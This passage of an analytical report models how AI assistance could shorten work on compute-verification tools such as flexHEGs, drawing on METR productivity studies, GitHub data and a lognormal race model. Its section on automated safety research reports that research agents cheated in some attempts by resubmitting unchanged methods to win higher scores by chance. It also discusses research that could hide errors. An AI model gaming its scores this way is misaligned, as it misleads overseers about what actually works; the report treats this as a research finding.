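With this much AI help, half coverage would come in late 2034 instead of at the end of 2037. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the remaining stages would take 7.1 years. Retrofitting existing servers, which avoids the wait for replacement, would take about 5.6 years instead of 8.4 under the same assumptions.

AI can speed up a much larger share of the work on software for recomputation or cryptographic proofs, and AI systems already write some formal proofs cheaply. AI can speed up almost none of the work on a chip registry, which mainly needs a law and inspectors.

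AI could also help the attackers, which would add rounds of testing. AI would cut each nine-month round of attack and repair to about six months, so an average of two rounds would take about 12 months. If it also lowered the design's chance of surviving a round from 50% to 40%, the average would rise to 2.5 rounds, and testing would take about 15 months.

### Developers who thought they were faster

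*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and programming. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI.

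Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

Overestimating AI's help is a new cause of the planning fallacy. If a manager cut a schedule by 24% because of AI, and the team then took 19% longer than originally scheduled, that mistake alone would produce an overrun ratio of about 1.6 (1.19 ÷ 0.76). If planners already count on AI's help in their estimates, AI could make overruns worse even while it makes projects faster.

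The slowdown in the first study is out of date. The study used AI tools from the first half of 2025, and its developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

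These savings correspond to a k of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part at all. METR calls the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for larger effects in the same data and estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. That analysis can't include the tasks the developers never submitted.

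### Evidence for larger speed-ups

Records of actual AI use give much higher figures. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By those estimates, AI made the work about 1.5 to 13 times faster. But the staff chose which tasks to give the agent, so the figures may show a high k for well-suited tasks without showing what share of a project those tasks make up.

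The most striking examples come from AI companies and their customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, which the company says would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the same model audited and repaired a 200,000-line program in under three hours, while its predecessor needed more than 20. A similar audit would be useful for a flexHEG's control software. However, sellers choose their best examples, and neither account describes an independent check for remaining flaws.

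METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged only from 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data.

For a project deadline, value is the better guide, because a dashboard doesn't bring a prototype closer. The five-year project with a 60% share takes 3.0 years if k is 3, but 4.1 years if k is 1.4. Even the lower values of k may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and concluded that both had overstated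 their gains.

Failure on harder tasks lowers the gains further. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecasts after studying how often Claude failed, and found that Claude succeeded less often on more complex work. The study used data from November 2025, so newer models may fail less often.

### More code than finished software

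A project can produce far more code and still reach its users only slightly sooner. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later activity.

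| Measure | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Lines of code rose about 17-fold, but releases rose much less. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do to review code and manage releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that level, extra code is a poor substitute for a missing reviewer.

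A simple version of their model shows how tight this limit is. Let c be the amount of code and h the human effort at the next stage, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, output is:

[½·c^(−3) + ½·h^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

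The speed-up formula also gives a 30% rise in releases if AI makes about 36% of the work behind a release 2.8 times faster. With the same overall speed-up, a five-year verification project would take 3.8 years. The comparison is rough because releases vary in size and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the matching did not account for. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

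Faster coding can also create extra work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. A verification tool needs more review than most software because experts from two rival governments have to accept the same code. They may also want to know which country's AI wrote it.

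### Automated safety research

AI assistance has better prospects of shortening work on safety research tools when a computer can score each attempt within an hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each kind, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

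Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on a safety test:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 40%.

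The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The leading method for each behaviour also beat the original model, in all ten cases, on a safety test that the agents never saw. Most of the gains carried over to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

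Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating and excluded them. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

This is strong evidence of a high k for problems with quick, reliable tests, but the same k would not apply to hardware. If every attempt needed a new test chip that took three months to make, 150 attempts, run five at a time, would take seven and a half years.

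Much of alignment research also lacks such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a model safe. This risk applies to Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability.

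### Anthropic's own pace

AI companies are well placed to benefit from AI assistance, since they have the newest models and much of their work is software. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development that the company can attribute to AI. It describes the model as "far from substituting for" Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

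Anthropic measured its own pace and also invited METR (2026) to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. According to Anthropic, METR's results were consistent with the company's own conclusion.

In the formula, with a k of 5, AI has to speed up 62.5% of the schedule to double the pace. A hardware team that promises to halve its schedule with AI is therefore claiming a larger speedup than Anthropic has sustained in its own work. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller gain, and future models could do more.

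### The race between the tool and the need

A verification tool is most useful if it is ready before the AI systems that make it necessary, such as systems that can take over AI research. Both dates are uncertain. A simple model treats each as a lognormal variable, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Let m1 be the median time until the tool arrives, m2 the median time until the need arises, and σ1 and σ2 the spreads of their logarithms. If the two are independent, the chance that the tool comes first is:

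Φ[(ln m2 − ln m1)/√(σ1² + σ2²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The formula works because the tool comes first whenever the logarithm of its time is smaller, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal.

Suppose the tool has a median of five years, the need has a median of four, and both spreads are 0.6. The P80 is then 8.3 years for the tool and 6.6 for the need. The value in the brackets is −0.26, so the tool has about a 40% chance of being ready before it is needed. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody ever finishes the tool, that chance falls to 32%.

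The choice of endpoint, a prototype or wide deployment, matters more than these refinements. If the median time until the tool is needed is four years, IFP's prototype, with a corrected P50 of 3.9 years, has about an even chance of being ready in time. Putting flexHEGs on half of the world's AI computing power has a P50 of 11 years and a P80 of 14 (a spread of about 0.3), so its chance is only about 7%. AI help that cut the 11 years to 7.9 would raise that chance to about 16%.

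### When AI speeds up both

If AI halved both medians, the tool's chance would stay at 40%, because the formula depends only on their ratio. But governments would have less time to react, because the gap between the medians would shrink from a year to six months.

AI is unlikely to speed up work on the tool as much as work on more capable AI. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, while hardware engineers have to wait for factories. The table assumes a k of 5, with AI speeding up 60% of the work on the tool and 75% of the work on more capable AI.

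| Case | Median for the tool | Median for the need | Chance the tool comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 5 years | 4 years | 40% |
| AI speeds up only the tool | 2.6 years | 4 years | 69% |
| AI speeds up both | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 28% |

Which row applies depends on where the four years came from. A forecast of advanced AI often already includes AI's help with the research, as do company leaders' predictions of full automation by 2028. Shortening such a forecast again would count the same help twice, so the 69% in the second row would be the fairer figure. A tool estimate based on older projects doesn't include AI's help, so it does need the adjustment.

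The size of the effect on AI research is also disputed. IFP reports that Anthropic's recent Mythos models are on a faster trend in Anthropic's tests, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also cites a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Chen and colleagues worry that safety work could fall behind because dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks lasting days, which makes each experiment slow.

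The two dates may also be correlated, because better AI could bring both forward and a chip shortage could delay both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the original 40% falls to about 35%, since a surprise that shifts both dates is less likely to change their order.

### Starting early and slowing down

In the original example, waiting a year to start work on the tool lowers its chance of coming first from 40% to about 29%. Spending more later may not make up for the lost year. Scher and Thiergart point out that some verification research needs "substantial serial time", meaning steps that people can't do in parallel. Their examples of projects that have to begin early include flexHEGs and data centres that both sides trust.

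AI assistance strengthens the case for starting the slow stages first. Software that takes a year to write today may take a few months with a better model in 2029, but the wait for a test laboratory will probably be just as long. Governments could also write the legal requirement early, but if they do so before engineers finish the prototype, it may describe the wrong device.

A deliberate slowdown of AI development would instead delay the date when the tool is needed. Help Net Security reports that Amodei has argued that AI should advance at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead of what models can do. If a slowdown increased the median time until the tool is needed from four years to six, the tool's chance of being ready in time in the original example would rise from 40% to 59%.

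Slower AI progress would also give the tool's developers weaker assistants. Suppose a slowdown doubles the 1.6 years in the last row of the table to 3.2 but also lowers the tool's k from 5 to 3, so the tool takes 3.0 years instead of 2.6. The chance that the tool comes first still rises, from 28% to 53%. It could rise further if companies moved researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work, which IFP proposes as part of pacing.

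But an international slowdown may itself need verification. IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but that this could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals. For now, a reliable agreement with other countries would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. If governments have to make a deal before the targeted tools are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.
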